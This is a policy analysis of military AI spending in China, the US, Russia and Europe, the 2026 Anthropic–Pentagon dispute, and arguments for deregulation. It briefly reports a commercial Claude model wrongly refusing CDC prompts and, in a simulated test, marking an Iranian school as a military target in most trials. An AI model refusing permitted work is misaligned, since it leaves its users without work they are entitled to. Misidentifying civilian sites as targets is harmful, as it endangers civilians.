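China's spending on military AI is secret, although some researchers think it is comparable to American spending. The best public evidence is what the People's Liberation Army asks companies to supply. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 of its AI-related requests published between January 2023 and December 2024, or about 375 a month.

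The researchers began with a larger collection of public documents, mostly tenders, requests for price quotations and notices of planned purchases. They used keywords and a language model to find the documents related to AI, and had the model translate them into English. They then read a large subset and compared the translations with the Chinese originals. This first study focuses on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later work.

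Many of the requests were for software to help officers make decisions. Some of it would collect news and social media posts to predict unrest or political tension abroad. Other systems would combine data from satellites, drones and ships to find and track targets. One would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The army also wanted a deepfake system that could draw on a library of images, sound and text in at least ten languages, and another to detect deepfakes.

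Probasco and colleagues saw a particular interest in countering American strengths. Several requests concerned identifying submarines by sound, an area where the United States has an advantage, and others concerned tracking satellites or jamming their signals. The army also seems to value decision software because it doubts its own officers' judgement. Most of the contracts were small, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than large-scale purchases.

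#### What the requests cannot show

A request shows what an army wants, but not whether it received a working product or issued one to its troops. The collection contains no classified documents or requests for major weapons, and it uses a broad definition of AI that includes data collection and some hardware. The wording can also mislead, because the Chinese word for "target" may refer to any object a sensor detects, and an "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics.

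Other researchers will struggle to check the findings. The documents are no longer online, and because they are sensitive, Probasco and colleagues do not identify the ones they quote. They also did not count requests by task or technique, because many were too vague to classify or involved several.

The study does not report a trend, which is its most important gap for judging the effect of domestic controls. It describes 2023 and 2024 together, so it shows that the army was seeking AI after the generative AI measures took effect, but not whether the army was seeking more than before. A monthly count could help, because the measures took effect eight months into the period. A drop would be surprising, because the measures do not cover the army's internal use.

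#### Suppliers and commercial models

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military Civil Fusion* analyses 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded in the same two years. The winners included 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one contract. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties were still the leading suppliers. But with so many suppliers, the army could probably replace any one that a civil regulation delayed.

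Commercial language models are also reaching the Chinese military. Probasco and colleagues found requests to install DeepSeek models, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* says that three years of procurement documents show the army adopting such models. Reuters found demand for Huawei's chips in tenders and patents from organisations linked to the army, but could not verify every tender outside researchers had shown it. China's rules on public AI services have evidently not stopped companies' models from reaching the military.

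Adoption may still be slow for other reasons. Chinese forces have little combat experience and lack some of the data needed to train military AI, such as the electromagnetic signatures of foreign radars, according to The Decoder's summary of an essay by the same three CSET researchers (*Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*).

### The parade in Beijing and the American response

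The clearest documented case of the United States reacting to China began in September 2025, when China used a parade to display several drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times article by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, reports that Pentagon officials concluded the American programme for such drones was behind China's and pressed companies to speed up. In March 2026, Anduril began building its Fury drone at a new factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official described this as part of an effort to close the gap.

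On its own, this account suggests that a Chinese parade led to an American factory. The dates show that the factory came first:

- **January 2025:** Anduril announces the factory and plans to start production in July 2026.
- **August 2025:** General Atomics, Anduril's competitor, flies its own drone for the first time.
- **September 2025:** China holds the parade.
- **January 2026:** Anduril chooses the Fury as the factory's first product.
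- **March 2026:** Production begins.
- **June 2026:** The US Air Force awards production contracts to both companies, four months early.
- **July 2026:** Anduril completes the first Ohio-built Fury after 126 days.

Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026) reports that Anduril originally planned to start production within 18 months of announcing the factory. AVweb's *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* gives the dates for General Atomics and the contracts. The United States had decided to develop these aircraft, and the companies had invested in them, before the parade. At most, the parade helped Anduril start production three months earlier than planned.

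Even that much is uncertain, because the Pentagon's view that it was behind comes from three unnamed officials, and the link between the early start and the Chinese display comes from only one. Reuters' *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026) connects surging American interest in unmanned aircraft to battlefield successes in Ukraine and Iran. The 2026 war with Iran began only weeks before production, so it can explain little of the early start, but the war in Ukraine could explain more. When Lieutenant General Steven Whitney presented the 2027 drone budget, he cited Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. Anduril also had a commercial reason to move quickly, because it was competing for an Air Force contract.

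The aircraft were still in development in late July 2026. In a test that month, a Fury carried out a strike against a simulated target with an inert missile. Air Force officials say a human operator will always decide whether to use weapons. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 such aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually wants 1,000.

CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 articles that Chinese military and defence experts published between 2020 and 2022, and found that many of these experts worried that their armed forces trailed the Americans in AI. The CSET researchers quoted by The Decoder describe a cycle in which each country's programmes spur on the other's, and note that some Chinese projects resemble Replicator. In August 2026, after the first Fury had left the factory, Emil Michael still warned that China could overtake the United States in technology,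 according to RIA Novosti's *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026).

These accounts fit the security dilemma well. They also suggest why domestic controls may have little effect on a rival. American officials were reacting to aircraft they could see, and none of the accounts mentions Chinese or American AI rules as a reason for speeding up or holding back.

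### Battlefield autonomy in Russia's war

Russia has few civil limits on AI, and it has been fighting in Ukraine since before the other powers adopted their main controls. Frenkel and colleagues cite two US officials who said that Russia was building Lancet drones that can circle an area and pick out targets on their own. They also said that Russia and China were experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions by itself. Neither claim shows how often Russian forces use such functions. Scharre noted in October 2025 that human pilots were still flying most of the drones over Ukraine.

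The war gives both sides a reason to automate, because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can recognise its target no longer needs that link. Russian forces can also test changes in combat and soon improve them. Whitney estimated that drones and the defences against them now evolve within weeks, while ordinary weapons production takes years.

Russia's progress is hard to measure because its budgets for military AI are not public. Analysts told Frenkel and colleagues that Russia had invested in autonomy and used the war to refine it. US officials also thought Russia was ahead of the United States in building factories for advanced drones, though this does not show that Russian drones have better AI. The available evidence suggests that development sped up during the war, but it includes no before-and-after figures to show by how much.

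### Europe after the AI Act

The European Union has the most extensive civil AI law of the four powers but the weakest public evidence about military AI spending. France, Germany and Poland are rearming, partly because they doubt that the Trump administration would defend NATO allies. Frenkel and colleagues list all three, along with Britain, among the countries that have widened the competition. Their rearmament came after the AI Act, but it also covers ammunition, tanks and air defence, so a larger defence budget does not prove higher spending on AI.

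Europe is also a poor test so far because the Act's high-risk duties, which are the part most likely to burden shared suppliers, do not apply until December 2027.

Britain could eventually be a useful comparison for France and Germany. It left the EU before the Act was passed but faces much the same threat from Russia. If military AI grew faster in Britain than in France and Germany after 2027, and nothing else explained the difference, the Act might have slowed growth in those two countries. Researchers would first need all three countries to count military AI spending in the same way.

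### How far the record shows expansion

Military AI appears to have expanded in the United States, China and the EU despite their very different civil laws, though the figures are stronger evidence for some than for others.

| Power | Main domestic controls | Record since then | Evidence of growth in military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pentagon directive revised in 2023; state laws on civilian developers from 2026 | Larger requests for AI and autonomy; Maven used against Iran; drone production under way | Strong, though definitions change and Congress may cut the 2027 request |
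| China | Generative AI measures from August 2023 | More than 9,000 army requests in 2023 and 2024; drones on parade in 2025 | Wide activity, but no yearly totals |
| European Union | AI Act passed in 2024; high-risk duties from December 2027 | General rearmament in several states | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Russia | Few civil limits | Target-selecting drones under development during the war in Ukraine | Likely, but based mostly on unnamed officials |

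The ranking in the last column partly reflects how much each government publishes. The United States debates its defence budget in public, so its growth is easy to see, but China may be expanding just as quickly. The table therefore cannot show whether states with lighter civil regulation expand faster.

The United States and China both continued to seek and acquire military AI after their domestic controls took effect. This is evidence against the claim that adopting AI rules at home stops military AI, though the controls may still have slowed its growth.

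Military AI spending can grow after a country adopts a control even if the control reduces it below what it would have been. Suppose a country spends $10 billion on military AI and would, without a control, raise this to $30 billion over three years. With the control, spending rises only to $24 billion. The control has reduced spending by $6 billion, or a fifth, but a comparison of before and after would show only growth of 140 percent.

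### Other causes of growth

The war in Ukraine is the most obvious alternative explanation for the growth. The full-scale war began in 2022, shortly before the controls, and showed armies what cheap drones could do. It influenced American and European budgets, and its effects also appear in the Chinese documents, which include a request for software to translate Ukrainian. The war would probably have increased demand for military AI even if no government had regulated civilian AI.

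AI also improved quickly in the same period, and some of the products that armies now want did not exist when the controls were drafted. DeepSeek, for example, was founded in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the Chinese army was asking for its models. Better technology can raise military demand, so an army could be buying more AI than before even if a control makes each purchase slower or more expensive.

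Secrecy could bias the comparison in either direction. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", with further details only in classified documents. If a control led an army to move sensitive projects out of public tenders, the number of tenders would fall even though the work continued. Published budgets might also fail to show a slowdown in secret programmes.

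There is no good example of a major military power that was similar to the others but adopted no controls. Russia comes closest in its civil law, but it is fighting a large war that affects its military AI far more than a lack of regulation could. Comparisons within one country may be more useful. The Pentagon's directive requires senior review for only some autonomous weapons. If reviewed weapons took longer to reach troops than exempt weapons of similar complexity, the difference would give a rough estimate of the delay caused by the review. Researchers would need the approval dates for each weapon.

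## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use

A 2026 dispute provides more direct evidence than budget totals because court filings record how a military responded when a supplier insisted on limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes. The Pentagon banned Anthropic and moved the work to the company's competitors, at least one of which says its own contracts contain similar limits.

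### The two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a usage policy for the Pentagon that was already looser than Anthropic's commercial one. It permitted, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

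Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published in February, Amodei (2026) stressed that the company wanted to help defend the United States. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said current models were too unreliable to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve reliability, but the department had not accepted.

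Anthropic objected to the use of Claude for surveillance of Americans. It argued that existing law was not written to address the new kinds of surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would offer Americans little protection. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about them than the user intended.

The department mainly argued that the government, not a company, decides how the armed forces fight within the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call the company in real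 time to request an exception. Such a call could take longer than commanders had in a fast-moving attack.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. An earlier note by the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, cites reports that US forces used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic then asked the Pentagon how they had used it. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use Michael had complained about.

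Neither side said that the two exceptions had stopped a planned operation. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Amodei said in his statement that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of the company's models. The dispute was mostly about future uses and who would decide on them, so it is weak evidence of what the armed forces would give up under a limit on something they already do.

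### The ban and the lawsuits

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive military systems. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. In Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), Anthropic says the department's latest contract language made "virtually no progress" on the two exceptions.

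Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds the April ruling and the rehearing request. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports the government's reply.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
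| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth bars military contractors from doing business with the company. |
| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department relies on two separate laws. |
| 9 March | Anthropic files one lawsuit in California and another in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. |
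| 26 March | The California judge suspends Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the other designation. |
| 1 May | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on two Anthropic models. It lifts them on 30 June. |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic. |
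| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the government by 2 to 1. |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says that it has stopped using Anthropic's products. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. |
| 18 November | The government urges the court to refuse. |

The June controls barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. Some analysts said the controls were meant to keep the Chinese government from gaining access to Mythos, a different aim from that of the February ban. If they were right, the controls were meant more to counter a rival than to further penalize Anthropic for its terms.

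The department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the judge in California struck down only one of the designations, so the other survived Anthropic's victory there. Michael still called the company a supply-chain risk in a CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after it went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. He complained in the interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His description covers much more than the two exceptions in the court's account of the negotiations.

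### Why the two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that the supply-chain risk label is meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Yet on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

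Lin also rejected the fear that Anthropic could interfere with its models remotely. Anthropic had given evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government replied that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it, and that the government would have seen the same risk if the company had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, but accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

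The D.C. Circuit majority considered the designation reasonable. In an opinion quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges took seriously the prospect that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. They also rejected the claim of retaliation. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read the law to mean that only what Anthropic did to its product mattered, not its motives. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that this reading turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor.

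Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two dangers, that Anthropic could switch off an installed model and that the model could refuse a task because of its training. Anthropic would need access to the installed model to switch it off, and the evidence in California was that it had none. But a model can refuse a task without anyone interfering, as happened in 2025 when a commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon could test for such refusals before using a model, though no test covers every situation in a war.

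In November, a test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI, found the opposite problem. Commercial models rarely refused to pick out military targets in simulated scenarios. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in Minab as a target in 69 percent of trials when told that the images were real, more often than any other model. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. They reflect badly on its safeguards but support its argument that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. However, the scenario was simplified and does not show how the military's own systems would behave.

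### Claude in use during the ban

The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and the military kept using Claude. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* describes staff feeding satellite images and drone footage from the Maven system into Claude and other models, partly to identify possible targets. This was not clearly a breach of Anthropic's terms, which did not forbid targeting work as long as humans made the decisions and the weapons were not fully autonomous.

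The government also wanted Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first released only to about 50 partners, in April, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. News reports cited in the California order said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it that month. NASA is a civilian agency, and Lin had already suspended Trump's order when the reports appeared. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was still removing Anthropic's products under the other designation, although the six months it had to do so had not run out. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was a separate national security matter for the whole government to handle.

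Lin considered such cooperation inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. But officials may have distrusted Anthropic and still wanted the model's cyber abilities enough to accept the risk. Either way, the exception suggests that a ban is hardest to maintain when a supplier offers something its competitors do not.

It is unclear whether any such use continues. A department spokesperson said the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Asked in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael gave a narrower answer, saying it was not using Claude for war activities, supply-chain activities or the tasks that Anthropic refuses to support.

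### What replacing Claude cost the military

The Pentagon could not easily switch suppliers in February. Anthropic said that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, and Michael later said that relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of the dispute. Nine weeks after Trump's order, the department had agreements with SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

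Accounts of how far the department had moved away from Claude are hard to reconcile. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline cites several people who said the department was still using Claude in the last week before its October announcement, including in operations against Iran. Several sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET and former defence official, took the delay in replacing Claude as a sign that such models are "not just plug and play".

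The department stopped using Claude a little over seven months after the order, more than five weeks past its own deadline. Claude stayed in place while the replacements arrived, so the department was not without AI during those months. The seven months show how long a determined customer, backed by a president's order, needed to remove one supplier from its systems during a war.

There is no good public evidence on whether the new models do the work as well as Claude. Michael said that troops using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to present the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. That official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not run AI agents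 or connect to an email inbox, so the comparison does not show that Claude itself was better.

The financial cost is also unknown. The Congressional Research Service lists the difficulty and expense of switching models among the questions Congress might want to examine. Contractors bore some of it. Their trade associations told the California court about cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and said members had to re-engineer products built with Claude.

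Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. By May its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, so even the full contract would have supplied about 0.2 percent of it. The wider ban was a greater threat. Anthropic told the court that it might lose several billion dollars in 2026 if the government's measures stood, because defence contractors and other customers would leave. A smaller company that depended on military work might have given in.

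### The terms that other suppliers accepted

The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says that the eight companies will provide their technology for "lawful operational use", wording similar to what Anthropic had refused. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI published principles under which its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. As described there, OpenAI's limits cover both of Anthropic's exceptions and add a third.

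The department may have found OpenAI's terms easier to accept because of who interprets them. OpenAI says that companies should help to inform decisions about military AI but not make them alone, whereas Michael believed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. If OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on Directive 3000.09, which its agreement cites, the department could loosen the limit by rewriting the directive. In an internal memo obtained by the press, Amodei dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department as "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor that had just won the work. Lin's ruling suggests another reason the department treated the companies differently, which is that the government objected less to Anthropic's limits than to its public criticism.

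OpenAI's principles do not show what the other seven companies accepted, and a supplier's restriction prevents a use only if every capable supplier insists on it. Suppose five developers can do a job and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing it. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The Pentagon's decision to use several models therefore weakens each company's bargaining position, even if most of the companies want limits. In practice their choices are not independent, because a company that has watched the government punish Anthropic may be less willing to refuse.

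Outsiders also have few ways to check whether the military respects such terms. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (July 2026), Senator Warren's office pressed the department about how it uses the new suppliers' tools. Anthropic had the same difficulty when its own limits were in force, because they existed only in the contract and the company could neither see the department's prompts nor block a forbidden use.

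The military ended the year with more suppliers and no known gap in its use of AI. The dispute may have hastened this change, but the Pentagon would probably have added suppliers anyway, since it had signed contracts with four AI companies in July 2025. Because the military could turn to other suppliers, Anthropic's restriction did not visibly slow military AI in the United States. The limits may still apply if OpenAI's contracts work as the company describes.

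### Why the case is not a test of China's response

The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported the April ruling as ordinary news in *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026), so Chinese readers could follow the dispute. But the report is not evidence that China's army changed a programme in response. The Chinese procurement documents that Probasco and colleagues studied can't show whether it did, because they end in December 2024.

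The case would be a weak test even with newer documents. China had no American pause to match or exploit, because US forces kept using Claude in a war until other models replaced it. A better test would need a restriction that covered all the main American suppliers, lasted long enough to delay a military system, and was visible to Chinese officials.

Chinese planners might still learn something about future restrictions from the dispute. They could conclude that American companies are unreliable partners for the US military, which would make the United States look weaker. They could also conclude that Washington will within months replace any company that refuses, in which case one American developer's promise to stay out of autonomous weapons would give them little reason to hold back.

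## How rivalry affects the decision to adopt or keep domestic controls

Fear of falling behind a rival can lead governments to weaken domestic controls or decide not to adopt them. The best public evidence of this concerns civil AI regulation.

### American deregulation and the race with China

In January 2025, within days of taking office, President Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. As Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the White House said the order's onerous requirements threatened American technological leadership, and Trump issued a new order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". On 27 January David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China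 would do the same".

Sacks was reacting to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had just caused a record fall in Nvidia's share price. But DeepSeek released R1 at about the same time as the repeal, so R1 can hardly have caused the repeal. The new president also had partisan reasons to cancel his predecessor's order.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Yet Dodge and Hochberg (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the plan mentions China only twice, and they complain that it lacks a geopolitical perspective.

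In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but Congress did not enact the ban. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing that May, he argued that America should beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Google had already asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI had warned that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American leadership.

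These statements show that competition with China was an argument for deregulation, but not that it was the decisive one. Deregulation would have saved the companies money and effort even without a Chinese rival. The administration also relaxed rules meant to hold China back. In May 2025 it withdrew a Biden-era rule on chip exports shortly before the rule was due to take effect, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. Rendall and colleagues add that the government later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that cared only about staying ahead of China would probably have kept those restrictions.

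The rivalry argument can influence policy even if some of the people who use it have other motives. It makes a rule seem to help a foreign power, which makes the rule politically harder to support. Trump was still using the argument in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

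### Britain's decision to put international principles first

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, takes almost the opposite view of the danger but has also put off a domestic law. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point. Asked about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has no timetable for a bill and hopes the G20 will agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards before then.

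Prime Minister Andy Burnham did not cite a rival among his public reasons for the initiative. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) names no competitor and justifies the initiative by the danger that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. In the committee transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he also cites a warning from the government's AI Security Institute and AI companies' own calls for intervention.

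The delay also began before the plan for an international compact. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes an AI bill expected since 2024 that never appeared. Abiri attributes an earlier postponement to worries about scaring off investment. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far its rules should go. The plan for a compact may therefore have given ministers a reason for a delay that would have happened anyway.

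Rivalry may still affect Britain through its main ally, the United States. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, backed an initiative on global AI rules led by Norway and Finland in September, but Britain did not join. Darren Jones, a former minister who criticised that decision, told LBC that the AI Security Institute has special access to American models, which gives the government a reason to stay aligned with Washington. If Britain waits for principles that the United States also accepts, and the United States refuses them because of China, US-Chinese competition will have delayed a British law.

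### Abiri's case against sacrificing regulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy of dropping safeguards to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if three assumptions hold: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that regulation slows development substantially, and that getting ahead adds more security than dropping safeguards removes. Abiri rejects all three, but the evidence is strongest against the first.

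#### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri argues that AI spreads too quickly for any country to keep a large lead. Running a model of a given quality becomes much cheaper within a year or two, many developers publish their models, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Abiri's figures on the gap between American and Chinese models date from early 2025. In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The real gap may be larger, because American companies have stronger unreleased models.

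Chinese developers have kept up partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one US official described this as Washington's main explanation for the narrower gap between US and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that the official is right, an American company that advances faster also speeds up its Chinese competitors by giving them a better model to copy.

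Even a short lead can be valuable if the leader maintains it. Abiri mentions that AI capabilities double about every six months. At that pace, a country that stayed six months behind the United States would always have about half of US capability.

A lead of a few months probably matters less for most military uses than it does for companies. The Pentagon took more than seven months to remove Claude from its systems, so a lead of that length could disappear before the armed forces had installed the better model. Cyber operations are an exception because a model that finds software flaws is useful almost immediately.

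Export controls may also do more than deregulation to preserve a lead. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access completely. If Moonshot is right, the United States could extend its lead without removing any safety rules at home. Abiri is more sceptical of such controls and cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by export controls spent more on research.

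#### Whether regulation slows development much

Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes mostly from other industries. In Britain, financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision got them to market 40 percent faster than those that used the standard approval process. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years.

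Both examples compare a faster form of regulation with a slower one. They show that governments can design rules well, but not that regulated companies develop products as quickly as unregulated ones. A drug company that waited 9.9 months for approval still waited longer than one that needed no approval. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main source of growth, but they were talking about digital assets, not AI.

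The evidence from AI itself is mixed. According to Abiri, China's security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months in 2023, but most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies knew what documents to submit. Only the longer delay could use up an entire lead. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing American banking regulation after the financial crisis, which burdened small banks the most.

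On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. If an American lead were six months long, six weeks would be almost a quarter of it. Anthropic evidently considered that loss acceptable, but it could end a voluntary delay early, which it could not do with a legally required one.

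How much regulation burdens developers depends on the rule. Incident-reporting requirements, like those in California and New York, take staff time but need not delay a release. Requiring a licence for every new model could delay each release by months.

#### Whether deregulation improves security

On the third assumption, Abiri argues that removing safeguards exposes a country to disinformation and cyberattacks now, to AI-assisted biological weapons within a few years, and later to AI that nobody can control. The danger from cyberattacks has become easier to see since Abiri wrote. Burnham told the committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

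A lead in AI does not always protect a country, because rivals can also use its own technology against it. Dodge and Hochberg describe a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work of spying on about 30 organisations. About four of the intrusions succeeded.

Domestic regulation would not necessarily reduce a danger just because the danger is serious. Abiri recommends labels that record where a picture or video came from, but a foreign intelligence service using its own model would leave them out. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a better example of a control that could help, because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order no matter which country's model the buyer used.

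Abiri also spends much more effort describing the dangers of deregulation than estimating what a country would lose if its rival got ahead, and whether deregulation brings a net security gain depends on both. For example, if an American lead deterred a war over Taiwan, that might outweigh many cyberattacks. Nobody knows whether it would, so Abiri gives good reasons to doubt a net gain but does not prove that there is none.

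### Whether regulation would bind only the United States

Dodge and Hochberg argue in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, that international limits on AI would be a disastrous mistake. They expect the United States to obey an agreement because its courts enforce treaties, and they expect the Chinese Communist Party to make sure China does not. They compare the violations they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They also think China wants an agreement because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down.

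Inspectors would struggle to detect cheating because the same model can be used to write a legal brief or plan a cyberattack, with no visible change in the data centre.

This argument is about treaties. Its point about cheating does not apply to domestic controls, because a state that adopts a unilateral restraint has received no promise that its rival could break. Its point about uneven burdens applies even more strongly, since a domestic law binds only the country that passes it. Whether that country loses much depends on how long a lead lasts and how much the rule slows development, which are questions Abiri raises.

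Beijing enforces AI rules on Chinese companies, as Baidu's delay shows, which also complicates the claim that rules would not bind them. But those rules serve the party's own aims and do not cover the army's internal use. Beijing would probably enforce a safety rule that it wanted for its own reasons and might ignore one that it had accepted only to slow the United States.

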